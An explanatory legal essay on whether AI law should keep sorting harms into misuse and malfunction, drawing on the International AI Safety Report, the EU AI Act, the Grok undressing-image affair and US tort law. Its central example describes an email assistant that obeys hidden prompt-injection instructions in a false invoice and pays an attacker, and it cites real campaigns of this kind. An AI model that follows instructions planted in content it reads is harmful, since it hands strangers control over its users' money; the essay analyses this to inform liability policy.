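# Misuse or malfunction: what AI law would gain and lose by giving up the distinction

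## What the split between misuse and malfunction is, and what could replace it

Writers on AI policy commonly sort AI harms by how they begin. Misuse is a person's use of an AI system to do harm, or against the purpose its maker set, such as cloning a voice to empty someone's bank account. When the person means to do harm, it is usually called malicious use. A malfunction is harmful behaviour that neither the system's maker nor its user wanted, such as making up a court ruling that a lawyer then cites.

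The two-way split classifies every harm as either misuse or malfunction. It interests lawyers because statutes and courts draw similar lines when they decide who must prevent a harm, who must report it and who must pay for it. Mixed cases are hard to classify because a person's misuse and a failure of the system both contributed to the harm.

### How the International AI Safety Report sorts risks

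A prominent version of the split is in the International AI Safety Report, a review of research on general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task. Governments started the report at the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) sort the risks into three groups in the second full edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Malicious use covers harms where someone deliberately uses an AI system to hurt others. Malfunctions are harms where the system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks come from wide use of the technology across society and the economy, and can arise even if nobody misuses a system and no system malfunctions. The first full edition, *International AI Safety Report* (2025), had the same three headings but listed more risks under them.

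| Category | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | Fake content that harms individuals; manipulation of public opinion; cyber offence; biological and chemical attacks | AI-generated content and criminal activity; influence and manipulation; cyberattacks; biological and chemical risks |
| Malfunctions | Reliability issues; bias; loss of control | Reliability challenges; loss of control |
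| Systemic risks | Labour market; global divide in AI research; market concentration and single points of failure; environment; privacy; copyright | Labour market; human autonomy |

"Loss of control" refers to scenarios in which AI systems come to operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it. Entries are missing from the right-hand column mostly because Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities. That left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, though nobody had decided that bias was no longer a malfunction.

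Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that their three categories are not "exhaustive or mutually exclusive" and that a risk may cut across several. Their chapter on malicious use, for example, covers people's dependence on AI, which they class as an unintended harm. Their section on loss of control, which they class as a malfunction, covers people who instruct a system to escape control, possibly out of malice. They also discuss prompt injection under both malicious use and malfunction. In this attack, someone slips malicious text into what an AI system reads, so that the system follows the text as an instruction. The section on cyberattacks covers it among attacks that target AI systems, and the section on reliability covers it as a way to make an AI agent (a system that takes actions with little human oversight) work against its user.

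The 2025 edition has similar mixtures. It also lists deliberate loss of control under malfunctions. Its privacy category, listed under systemic risks, covers both accidental leaks of training data and criminals' use of AI to infer secrets about particular people. The *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024) had a separate heading for "cross-cutting risk factors", conditions that contribute to several risks at once. That heading is more useful for background conditions than for a single incident with two causes.

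An ambiguity in the 2026 glossary matters more for law. The glossary defines a malfunction as a failure to operate "as intended by its developer or user", but the developer and user may want different things. If a criminal persuades a chatbot to produce working malware despite its safeguards, the criminal gets the intended result and the developer does not. This could be read as malicious use only, or also as a malfunction because the safeguards failed. Counting behaviour as a malfunction only when neither the developer nor the user wanted it removes the ambiguity, but it classifies some failed safeguards as misuse.

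The categories are not binding, and they bear on legal duties only where lawmakers adopt them. Bengio and colleagues make no specific policy recommendations and call their work "not prescriptive about what should be done". The 2025 edition likewise does not comment on which policies would be appropriate. IISD, a policy institute, summarises the 2026 edition as recommending several layers of risk management, but that is a finding about technique and creates no legal duty.

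Lawmakers may also take a word and change its meaning. In the EU AI Act, the Union's main law on AI, "systemic risk" refers to large-scale harm from general-purpose models, while Bengio and colleagues use it to mean diffuse social effects. The report is still likely to have some influence on law. Lawyers at the firm Covington, writing on its blog Inside Privacy, expect the evidence in the 2026 edition to serve as a reference point for coming regulation. A legislature that borrowed the headings along with the evidence would give legal force to categories that serve to organize a report.

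### The parties and the three legal questions

The developer is the firm that builds an AI model or system (called the "provider" in EU law). The deployer is an organisation or professional that uses the system in its work. The user is the person who gives it instructions, often an employee or a customer of the deployer. The victim is whoever suffers the loss. One party can fill two of these roles, and an outsider can cause harm without filling any of them.

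Whether a harm counts as misuse or malfunction can affect who must prevent it. The natural precautions against misuse are screening users, refusing some requests and watching for abuse, while those against malfunction are testing and repair. To assign duties by category, lawmakers would have to decide in advance which danger they were dealing with.

The distinction can also affect who must report the harm. If a reporting rule covers only failures of the system, a firm can decline to report an incident that it regards as an outsider's abuse. Lawmakers could write the rule to cover both, as the 2026 glossary does by defining incident reporting to include systems that have "failed or been misused".

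Who must pay depends largely on the kind of liability. Negligence is liability for harm caused by failing to take reasonable care. The victim has to show, roughly, what a careful firm would have done differently and that doing it would have prevented the loss. Strict liability is liability for harm without proof of carelessness, so a firm that took every sensible precaution can still have to pay. It has its own conditions, though, and for products the usual one is a defect, the legal fault that makes a manufacturer liable.

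The labels "misuse" and "malfunction" therefore matter in different ways under negligence and strict liability. A developer facing a negligence claim can argue that a criminal caused the loss and that reasonable care would not have stopped it. Under strict liability, reasonable care is no defence, but the developer can still argue that the product was sound and somebody misused it. Bengio and colleagues list assigning liability for harm by AI agents as an open challenge for policymakers, particularly when several agents interact and it is hard to find out when and how something failed.

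### Two easy cases and a hard one

A fraudster who has a chatbot write scam letters and sends them out is misusing it. The letters are fluent and persuasive, which is what people want from a chatbot. Bengio and colleagues describe frauds with AI-generated voices and video in which executives approved transfers of millions. They also cite a study in which participants mistook a model's text for a human's 77% of the time after a five-minute conversation. Perhaps the developer should have made the chatbot refuse, but a request for a dishonest letter about an unpaid bill may look just like a request for an honest one.

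In the second case, a patient asks a medical chatbot how much of a drug to take, and the chatbot invents a dose. The patient asked in good faith and the developer wanted a correct answer, so this is a malfunction. In one study that Bengio and colleagues cite, models gave potentially harmful answers to 19% of the medical questions.

The invoice case is harder. A developer sells an AI assistant that reads email and carries out office tasks. A company buys it, connects it to the accounts department's inbox and the company's payment system, and lets it pay invoices without a person checking them first. An attacker, who is not a customer of the developer and has no dealings with the company, emails a false invoice along with instructions for the assistant that are hidden from human readers. The assistant follows them and pays. By the time anyone at the company looks, the money is gone and nobody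 can find the attacker. In the basic version, the company loses its own money, so it is both deployer and victim. If the money belonged to a client, the client is the victim.

Attackers do try this. *Prompt Injection Goes After the Inbox* (Trent, 2026) describes a campaign that the security firm Sublime Security observed on 22 October 2026, in which emails carried false invoices for around $88,000 and instructions aimed at AI agents that read email. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security firm Barracuda found phishing emails that targeted both a human and an AI. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler found websites with hidden text meant to make agents send cryptocurrency. These reports document attempts, so they show that the threat exists but not how often an assistant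 actually pays.

Three things went wrong in the invoice case: the attacker set out to steal, the assistant treated a stranger's text as an instruction from someone authorized to give one, and the company had removed the check that would probably have caught the mistake. Bengio and colleagues observe that failures of AI agents can cause harm directly, with no chance for a human to step in. In discussing loss of control, they also list permission to start financial transactions among the features of a deployment that affect how bad the outcome can get.

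They add that prompt injection is particularly hard to defend against, because the malicious text arrives in content that neither the user nor the developer controls. The developer can plead that nobody knows how to build an assistant that always resists it. But if the weakness is known and unsolved, the developer has good reason to have a person check the assistant's payments, and one may also wonder why it offered unchecked payments at all.

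The company's part in this is fairly ordinary. Australia's cyber security centre says criminals often target small businesses because their payment approvals tend to rely on trust and email, without independent verification, according to Dynamic Business' *The new phishing trick aimed at the AI reading your inbox*. If a clerk had paid the same invoice, people would call it fraud and wouldn't ask whether the clerk was defective.

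### Does grading blur responsibility, or does the split?

One objection to grading cases is that every party could blame another. Suppose a regulator or court scores each incident on how far anyone intended harm, how much control the deployer had and how badly the system failed. The developer would point to the attacker's intent and the deployer's lack of checks, the deployer would point to the system's failure, and the hearing would become an argument over scores. A developer who expects to be liable for only a fraction of the harm also has less reason to fix the product. With plain labels, even crude ones, firms at least know beforehand which harms they are responsible for.

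The opposing position is that the split already lets each party do this. In the invoice case, the developer calls the loss misuse because a criminal caused it, while the company calls it a malfunction because the assistant did something nobody at the company wanted. Both descriptions are true. If the label decides the case, the party that wins the argument over it escapes all liability, and the attacker, whom everybody blames, is not there to pay.

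Part of this disagreement is about facts. The split has a real loophole if courts treat "somebody misused it" as settling the case. If they treat misuse as one circumstance among others, the loophole is smaller than it looks, and closing it would achieve less. Whether the worry about blurred responsibility is justified also depends on facts, such as whether two people who score the same incident reach similar scores, and whether any duty depends on the score.

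### Three alternatives that are easy to confuse

People who want to give up the split may have different replacements in mind. One is a set of graded dimensions, which are separate scales for scoring a case. Several taxonomies of AI risk already use more than one dimension. In the invoice case, the attacker's intent would score at the top, the company's control over payments would score high, and its control over the incoming text would score low. The scores describe what happened, but they create no duty without a further rule, such as a requirement that firms report every incident above a certain level of severity.

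Percentage shares of fault determine only who pays after a harm, not what anyone has to test or report. Under comparative fault, a rule that divides damages among the parties by their percentage of blame, a court might assign 50% to the attacker, 30% to the company and 20% to the developer. On a loss of $100,000, the developer's share is $20,000 and the company's own share is $30,000. The attacker can't be found, so the law needs another rule for who bears the remaining $50,000.

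The complaint that grading encourages parties to blame each other fits percentage shares better than graded dimensions, unless a later rule converts the scores into shares. Shares have to add up to 100, so the developer saves money with every point it moves onto the company. Scores on different dimensions can be independent of each other. For example, proof that the attacker acted with full intent does not change the company's score for control over payments.

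Rules that ignore the cause of an incident avoid having to sort it into misuse or malfunction. A reporting rule could cover every wrongful payment above a fixed sum, whether a thief or a software fault caused it. A compensation rule could make the deployer, or the developer, refund every such payment to the client who lost the money. Under such rules nobody gains from relabelling an incident, but a careful firm may have to pay for a stranger's crime. Strict liability is close to this kind of rule but not quite the same, because if the law requires a defect, somebody still has to find out what went wrong.

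## How the EU AI Act divides duties between providers and deployers

Duties under the EU AI Act depend mostly on how risky a system is and on whether a firm is its provider or deployer. The Act has no general rule that sorts harms into misuse and malfunction, but misuse matters at particular steps, and its effect differs between them.

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act, postponing many of the duties and adding two bans. The law firm Osborne Clarke's mark-up of the Act, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), shows the articles as they now stand.

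### Which systems the duties cover

The main duties of providers and deployers apply only to high-risk systems. Roughly, these are AI systems in regulated products such as medical devices (Annex I of the Act) and systems for listed purposes such as hiring, credit scoring and policing (Annex III). The Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes, so the boundary may become clearer.

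These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026 for the listed purposes and 2 August 2027 for products. Lawmakers postponed them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively because, according to the amending law's preamble, technical standards and national authorities were running late. A type of system already on the market by then can generally stay there without meeting the new requirements until its design changes significantly.

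Paying invoices is not on the list, so the assistant in the invoice case is probably not high-risk. Its developer and the company would then have almost none of these duties, whether the payment is called misuse or malfunction. Ranking job applicants is on the list. If the developer also sold the assistant for ranking applicants whose CVs arrive by email, the assistant would be high-risk, presumably even when handling invoices, because the classification applies to the system and not to each task.

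The Commission can add uses to the list through something like a graded assessment. Article 7 requires it to consider eleven criteria, including how autonomously the system acts, whether a person can override it and how easily the result can be reversed. The invoice assistant would rate as risky on these. However, the Commission can add only uses that fall within the areas already listed and threaten health, safety or fundamental rights, which a company's loss of money hardly does. The assessment decides whether a use goes on the list, but a provider's duties do not vary with how risky the use is rated.

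### Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3 defines the intended purpose as the use that the provider intends, as specified in its instructions, technical documentation, advertising and sales statements. The provider therefore sets the intended purpose itself, but it can't easily limit that purpose in the manual while advertising broader uses. If the manual describes an assistant that drafts payments for approval and the brochure advertises one that pays bills unattended, the intended purpose probably includes paying bills unattended.

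Reasonably foreseeable misuse is use of an AI system outside its intended purpose that may result from "reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems". The definition applies whether or not the user is malicious. If the behaviour is foreseeable, it covers both an employee who has the assistant summarise a colleague's medical file out of laziness and one who has it forge a receipt.

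The invoice case does not fit the definition neatly. The company used the assistant for exactly what the developer sold it for, so the company did not misuse it. The attacker wanted something outside the intended purpose, but it is doubtful whether emailing a stranger's assistant counts as "use" of it. A developer would argue that only the people who operate a system use it. The company could answer that the definition includes interaction with other systems, and that an email account is one. It could also argue that foreseeable misuse can include deliberate wrongdoing, because the European Union says in the recitals on the 2026 bans that providers must plan for foreseeable circumvention of safeguards. Foreseeability would be easier to show, since security firms have published examples of such emails.

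### What the provider must do in advance

Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system to run a risk management process for as long as the system is in use. The provider must identify known and reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also evaluate the risks from intended use and reasonably foreseeable misuse, and any others found in data gathered after the sale, and then adopt measures to address them.

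The wording of paragraph 2 in Osborne Clarke's text gives a provider's lawyer a weak argument that the provider must study misuse but need not do anything about it. Paragraph 2(a), on identifying risks, mentions only intended use, and paragraph 2(b), on evaluating them, adds misuse, but the duty to adopt measures in paragraph 2(d) refers only to risks identified under 2(a). The argument is weak because paragraph 5 requires the provider to design out or reduce, as far as technically feasible, the risks it has identified and evaluated under the whole of paragraph 2.

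Other limits probably matter more in practice. Article 9 concerns only risks that the provider can reasonably reduce through design, development or technical information, and it allows acceptable risk to remain. The risk must also be to health, safety or fundamental rights. A thief who takes money from a company's account doesn't obviously endanger any of these, though the company could point out that the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights protects property. Article 9 may therefore not cover the false invoice, even for a high-risk version of the assistant.

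Article 15 is a better fit. A high-risk system must be resilient to errors and faults, and to "attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance". Where appropriate, the provider must take measures against inputs designed to make the model err. An email with hidden instructions is close to a textbook example of such an input. Proof that a criminal sent it would not excuse a provider whose assistant was too easy to fool, because the provider has to build the assistant to resist criminals. The amending law's recitals likewise list vulnerability to attack beside bias and unpredictable behaviour among the risks "inherent to AI systems".

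It is still unclear how resilient a system must be. The Act requires measures appropriate to the circumstances and the risks, and no known defence stops every prompt injection. The technical standards that might answer the question are among those that have been delayed.

The provider's instructions must also describe foreseeable misuse that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights, and state the level of robustness and cybersecurity the provider has tested. The provider must design the system so that a person can oversee, override and stop it. Under Article 14, the provider can build these controls into the system or specify controls for the deployer to set up. That choice largely determines who is at fault when a control is missing.

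### What the deployer must do, and when it becomes the provider

Under Article 26, a deployer must follow the provider's instructions, assign competent people to oversee the system, and monitor how it runs. If the deployer has reason to think the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must tell the provider or distributor and the authorities, and stop using the system. It must also keep any automatic logs it controls for at least six months. In the invoice case, the logs might be the only evidence of what the assistant read before it paid.

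Whether the company met its duties depends mostly on the developer's instructions. If they required a person to approve every payment, the company broke Article 26 when it let the assistant pay alone. If they offered unattended payment as an ordinary setting, the company followed them, and the question is again how the developer designed oversight. The deployer's duty to ensure that input data is relevant makes little difference in either case, because it covers only data that the deployer controls, and the company doesn't control what strangers send.

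The attacker has no duties under these articles. A deployer is someone who uses an AI system "under its authority", and a thief who writes to an inbox has no authority over the assistant that reads it. Incident databases don't always exclude attackers from the deployers. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) applied the Act's definitions to about 9,000 recorded incidents. It notes that the AI Incident Database, a public collection of such incidents, lists the hackers in one Meta incident as deployers alongside Meta, whose system they had exploited.

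The same study suggests that deployers are harder to identify than providers. Allmendinger and colleagues had two language models independently identify the parties in a sample of the incidents, and measured their agreement by Cohen's kappa, on which 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Over three runs, kappa was 0.86 to 0.92 for the provider and 0.66 to 0.84 for the deployer. The models worked from incident records and news articles, so the scores are only rough evidence of how clear the two roles would be in a legal finding.

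Under Article 25, a deployer becomes a provider if it puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of a system that isn't high-risk so that it becomes high-risk. Suppose the developer sold the assistant only for correspondence and invoices, and the company decided on its own to have it rank job applicants. The company would then be the provider of a high-risk system, with all the duties in Articles 9 and 15. The developer would no longer be the provider of that system, but it would still have to help, for example by handing over documentation and explaining known failures, unless it had clearly specified that its product was not to be turned into a high-risk system.

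The whole provider role moves from one firm to the other, so one firm always has the full set of duties and knows it. But the new provider may be a firm of twenty people that cannot retrain the model, while the developer, which can, has protected itself with a sentence in its terms. Letting the assistant pay without approval would not make the company a provider, because the assistant would still be paying invoices, and choosing a setting the developer supplied is hardly a substantial modification.

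Breaching these duties can lead to a fine, capped for most of them at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)*. A fine doesn't return the company's money. Compensation depends on national law and, for some victims, the EU Product Liability Directive.

### General-purpose models and the Code of Practice

An assistant like this one usually runs on a general-purpose model, which another firm may have built. Providers of such models have separate duties, which already apply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate the models, restrict their access to the market and fine providers up to 3% of turnover or €15 million.

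For the most capable models, the distinction between misuse and malfunction has almost no role. The Act defines their "systemic risk" by its scale and its effects on matters such as health, security and fundamental rights, regardless of how the harm begins. Recital 110 lists intentional misuse alongside unintended problems of control, where a model departs from what people meant it to do. It also lists the model's reliability, autonomy and access to tools as influences on the risk. Recitals are not binding by themselves, but Article 55 takes the same approach and imposes a single set of duties. The provider must test the model, including by attacking it, and must assess and reduce systemic risks and their sources. It must also keep the model secure and report serious incidents.

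The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025, describes how a provider can meet these duties. Its safety and security chapter groups the sources of systemic risk under capabilities, propensities and affordances. Capabilities are what a model can do, such as carrying out a cyberattack or operating a computer. Propensities are what it tends to do, such as making things up or acting against human intent. Affordances are features of the model's setting and release, such as the tools it can reach, how closely people oversee it and how easily someone can remove its safeguards.

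The invoice case fits under every heading: the model can operate a payment system, it tends to follow instructions in text from strangers, and the company gave it access to the money with nobody monitoring it. A provider that describes the risk this way need not decide whether it is misuse or malfunction.

This is partly a graded scheme, because under the Code each provider defines tiers of risk for its models and decides in advance which tiers it will accept. But the tiers are based mainly on capabilities, with propensities as an optional addition. Each provider also writes its own tiers, so the third tier at one firm need not match the third tier at another. The tiers are meant for deciding whether to develop or release a model, and they provide no way to score a past incident or divide the blame for it.

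In the amending law, the European Union also describes codes like this one as having "limited legal effect". A provider can rely on a code that has passed an official assessment, but following it does not create a presumption that the provider complies with the Act. A single false invoice would in any case be far too small to count as a systemic risk, but a flaw in one popular model that let someone rob thousands of firms with the same email might qualify.

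### Reporting a serious incident

Article 3 defines a serious incident as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

Under Article 73, the provider of a high-risk system must report such an incident to the market surveillance authority, the national body that supervises products. The provider must report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident or is reasonably likely to have caused it, and in any case by a deadline counted from when it learns of the incident. The Code of Practice has a similar timetable for models with systemic risk.

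| Result | High-risk system (Article 73) | Model with systemic risk (Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|
| Serious disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days | 2 days |
| Widespread infringement in several member states | 2 days | No separate limit |
| Serious cybersecurity breach | No separate limit | 5 days |
| Death | 10 days | 10 days |
| Other serious harm | 15 days | 15 days |

A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider, and then the importer or distributor and the authorities.

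An incident caused by misuse probably counts. The word "incident" has to cover something that "malfunctioning" does not, and "indirectly" leaves room for a human act between the system's output and the harm. In an example from the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73, published in September 2025, a system misreads a medical scan and the harm follows from the doctor's decision. But that example involves an error by the system, so a provider could still argue that a system which does exactly what a criminal asks has had no incident of its own. The Code of Practice leaves less room for this argument, because the provider's report should cover the inputs that led to the harmful output and how any safeguards failed or were bypassed.

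In the invoice case, the label of misuse or malfunction is the smaller obstacle to applying Article 73. The assistant is probably not high-risk, so the article would not apply to it. If it were high-risk, the loss would still have to be "serious harm to property", and Article 3 sets no minimum amount. The $88,000 in the emails that Sublime Security found could ruin a small firm but barely affect a bank. It is also unclear whether money lost from an account counts as harm to property.

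The reporting duty in Article 73 will probably apply to few systems before December 2027. Lawmakers did not postpone the article itself, but it concerns high-risk systems, and the rules that determine which systems are high-risk do not apply until then.

Allmendinger and colleagues point out that any incident reports go to the authorities, not to the public. They matched 1,901 incidents to the securities filings of the US-listed companies involved and found that the companies had reported fewer than 2% of them. Those filings are meant to inform investors, so the figure is weak evidence of how companies would behave under a safety rule, but it suggests that the public shouldn't expect to hear of many incidents from the firms. California's and New York's frontier AI laws also include incident reporting for developers of the largest models.

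### The Grok images

Grok is a chatbot made by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and built into the social network X. In late 2025 and early 2026, users found that it would edit photographs to undress the people in them on request. According to Privacy International's *Collateral Damage*, ordinary pictures posted online were enough. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. The news site netzpolitik.org reported on 7 January that Grok was still producing sexualised images of women and minors. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) describes the legal trouble this could bring for Musk.

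In early January, X announced that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as if they had uploaded it. This treats the affair as misuse, which is partly accurate because users did ask for the pictures. Vergnolle, however, holds the company responsible. According to internal documents, Grok's safety team reportedly had two or three people for most of 2025, while the chatbot had an estimated 83.5 million monthly users by the end of the year. Vergnolle concludes that the safeguards were missing because the company had removed them or never built them.

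It would be hard to call this a malfunction, because the users got what they wanted and, if Vergnolle is right, the company had at least chosen not to prevent it. If the only other option is to call it misuse, that draws attention away from the company, which was the only party that could have stopped all the images at once.

The Commission acted first under a different law, the Digital Services Act, which requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks that stem from their services. Its investigation of X under that act was still going in early December 2026. X had by then produced three yearly risk reports. Vergnolle found that none of them assessed Grok, and one rated the spread of child sexual abuse material as a "low risk item". X could not have escaped this duty by blaming users, but it avoided examining the problem by leaving Grok out of the reports.

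Lawmakers also amended the AI Act. The timing makes a connection to Grok very likely, and the law firm Slaughter and May called Parliament's proposal timely in view of recent headlines. However, the amending law doesn't name Grok, and its recitals refer more generally to the widespread use of AI systems that make such images. Parliament approved the amendments in June by 423 votes to 57 (Stanciuc, 2026, *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*). The bans have applied since 2 December 2026, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover (European Commission, *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*).

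The amended Article 5 applies different tests to providers and deployers. A provider may not market a system intended to make child sexual abuse material or realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. It also may not market one that foreseeably and reproducibly produces such material without significant technical modification, unless the system has reasonable and adequate safeguards. Those safeguards must account for foreseeable misuse and correct misuse that people observe or report. A deployer breaks the rule only by using a system for the purpose of making such material. Under the recitals, accidental images don't count against the deployer.

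Under this test, X's statement about its users would be no defence for the provider, because the safeguards are meant to stop users who ask for such images. But a provider with good safeguards is not liable every time somebody defeats them. This was disputed during the drafting. AlgorithmWatch (2026), a group that studies the social effects of automated systems, argued that providers with appropriate safeguards should not be liable for third parties' misuse or for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. It was especially worried about open-source developers. Slaughter and May reported that Parliament's earlier text would have exempted both developers and users if they had effective safety measures. The final version keeps a form of that exemption for providers, but their safeguards must withstand foreseeable tricks that need no significant technical work.

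Euronews (2026) describes the ban as moving the main burden from users to companies, and quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, as saying "we are going against the technology itself". The enacted text is milder, since providers may still develop models that can make such images, and a system with adequate safeguards remains legal.

The ban may also not cover ordinary users. Article 5 refers to deployers, and a person who uses AI in a personal, non-professional activity is not a deployer, though Stanciuc writes that the ban covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. An authority might argue that undressing a colleague's photograph is not a purely personal activity. Otherwise, such users fall under criminal law, which the amendments leave in place. The Commission could settle the point in its guidelines on the bans, which are open for comment in draft until 8 January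 2027.

Another gap concerns where the images come from. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They found that about one in six of the women were depicted in sexual deepfakes or associated with them. Most of the harm is on small sites, often outside the EU. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover misuse of open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. They also propose "failure to prevent" liability, based on a British model, for app stores, hosts and payment firms.

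Vergnolle wonders whether the EU needed new rules or better enforcement of those it had. The amendments tie the two together, because for AI built into a very large platform, officials start with the platform's own risk assessment under the Digital Services Act. If a platform leaves its chatbot out of that assessment, as X did, officials have nothing about the chatbot to review. The AI Office, the Commission's supervisor for AI, can still open its own investigation. In a joint analysis summarised in *The AI Omnibus*, AlgorithmWatch and other rights groups complain that a headline ban distracts from the safeguards that the same law delayed.

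### How far the Act depends on the split, and what falls outside it

In most of the Act, a provider gains little by proving that somebody misused its system, because it must account for foreseeable misuse in its risk management, instructions and human oversight measures, and must protect the system against outsiders. The distinction between misuse and malfunction matters most for deployers under the new bans, where a deployer's liability depends on whether it meant to make the prohibited images.

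For providers, the more useful defence is that nobody could have foreseen the misuse. On this point the Act does treat malfunction and misuse differently. Article 15 requires a high-risk system to perform consistently at an appropriate level of accuracy, with no exception for faults the provider did not foresee. It also requires protection against attacks by outsiders, including novel ones, though the protection need only be appropriate to the risk. No comparable requirement covers misuse by an authorised user, and Article 9 did not oblige the provider to evaluate such misuse in advance unless it was reasonably foreseeable.

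Some uses therefore fall outside both the intended purpose and foreseeable misuse. Two employees might pass trade secrets to a competitor by encoding them in the assistant's draft payments. A skilled user might spend weeks retraining an open-weight model to remove its safeguards, although anyone who then puts the altered system on the market can become its provider and take on the provider's duties. Foreseeability is a matter of degree and evidence, so no fixed list of such uses exists, and a provider and a regulator may well disagree about a particular use.

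The category of unforeseeable misuse also shrinks with experience. A provider has to evaluate risks revealed by monitoring its system after the sale, so a misuse that was once a surprise becomes a known risk. The first victims of a new kind of misuse therefore get the least protection. Prompt injection is already well known, so a developer who sells a high-risk assistant after December 2027 could not plausibly call a false invoice with hidden instructions unforeseeable.

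## When another person's misuse limits the developer's liability

What a US developer must pay after somebody misuses its system also depends largely on foreseeability. Mostly this falls under tort law, which lets people sue for compensation when someone has wronged them. State judges built up most of tort law case by case, so it applies to AI without any new statute. The American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises the rules in the Restatements, which courts often follow but don't have to.

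### How a wrongdoer affects a negligence claim

A victim who sues for negligence must prove that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, that the breach caused the harm, and that the harm was of a kind the defendant should be liable for. Another person's wrongdoing can weaken the claim on any of these points, but it does not automatically defeat it.

Judges decide whether a duty exists, and they can rule on grounds of public policy that a whole class of defendants owes none. The law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), quotes the official comment on section 19 of the Restatement (Third) of Torts for physical and emotional harm, which covers ordinary businesses whose products customers may misuse, such as car or gun sellers. A seller can foresee that some buyers will drive recklessly or shoot someone, but under the comment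 a judge should review claims against the seller before a jury hears them. Courts have held, for example, that a car dealer need not check whether a customer has a driving licence. A developer could argue that selling an AI office assistant is just as ordinary.

If there is a duty, section 19 helps the victim. Under it, conduct can be careless precisely because it foreseeably permits or combines with someone else's wrongdoing. The attacker's crime in the invoice case is then part of the case against the developer, because the carelessness lies in letting strangers give the assistant orders. Causation is not much of an obstacle either, since the money would have stayed in the account if either the email or the assistant's weakness had been absent, so both caused the loss.

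The last step deals with intervening acts, which come between the defendant's conduct and the harm. An intervening act is "superseding" if it frees the defendant from liability. Under Section 34, when someone else's independent act intervenes, the defendant is liable only for harms that result from the risks that made its own conduct wrongful. If the developer was careless because a stranger's email could trigger a payment, the harm from the false invoice results from that risk, and the attacker's criminal intent makes no difference.

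Suppose instead that the assistant replies to a burglar's email, saying that the accounts department is away until Monday, and the burglar steals the computers. The assistant has again helped a criminal, but the developer's carelessness about payments would not make the developer liable for the theft, because a tendency to pay false invoices does not make burglary more likely.

The economic-loss rule is less obvious but may matter more in the invoice case. Under this rule, US courts restrict negligence claims for purely financial loss, where nobody is hurt and nothing is damaged. Ramakrishnan notes that it could hinder a claim by a bank customer whose money a hacker had stolen with a model's help. It could equally hinder a claim by the company, whose contract with the developer may also cap what it can recover, or by a client whose money the assistant paid out.

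### Misuse as a defence in product claims

Victims often add a strict liability claim for a defective product. Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, describes the recognised kinds of defect. A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its blueprint, like a bottle with a hairline crack. It has a design defect if the blueprint itself is too dangerous, and a warning defect if the maker doesn't warn of a risk that isn't obvious. For design defects, most courts weigh the product's risks against its usefulness, which brings the supposedly strict rule close to negligence.

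A manufacturer can argue in its defense that the victim or someone else misused the product. The rules vary by state, but unforeseeable misuse generally limits the manufacturer's liability much more than foreseeable misuse does. Under California's standard jury instruction, the manufacturer must prove that the misuse was so extraordinary that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it, and that the misuse should therefore count as the sole cause of the harm. Car makers have to consider how their cars behave in a crash because crashes are foreseeable, even though they are not an intended use. If the misuse was foreseeable but careless, a court can still reduce the damages under comparative fault.

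Courts disagree about a manufacturer's responsibility for dangers that others add to its product. Sharkey relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others added to its equipment. Sharkey takes the case to mean that a manufacturer can be liable for later harm that it had reason to expect. On that reading, the maker of an image generator might have to add safeguards once it learned that people were retraining it to make abusive images of children.

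*DeVries* was a maritime case, however, and California's highest court had already reached the opposite result in a similar case. In *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), which Ramakrishnan cites, the court refused to hold manufacturers liable for dangerous parts that others supplied when their own components weren't defective, partly because it doubted that manufacturers could insure against such risks. Many of the chatbot lawsuits are in California, so *O'Neil* may matter more to them. But it protects only manufacturers whose own parts weren't defective, and a victim would argue that a model with weak safeguards is defective.

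All this assumes that a chatbot is a product, which is unsettled, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). Courts have traditionally applied product liability to physical goods, not services. Sharkey would have them ask whether the thing exposes society to grave and widespread harm. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a federal judge in Florida allowed product claims about the design of a chatbot app to proceed, but not claims about the ideas the app expressed.

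### Whether developers should pay for all misuse

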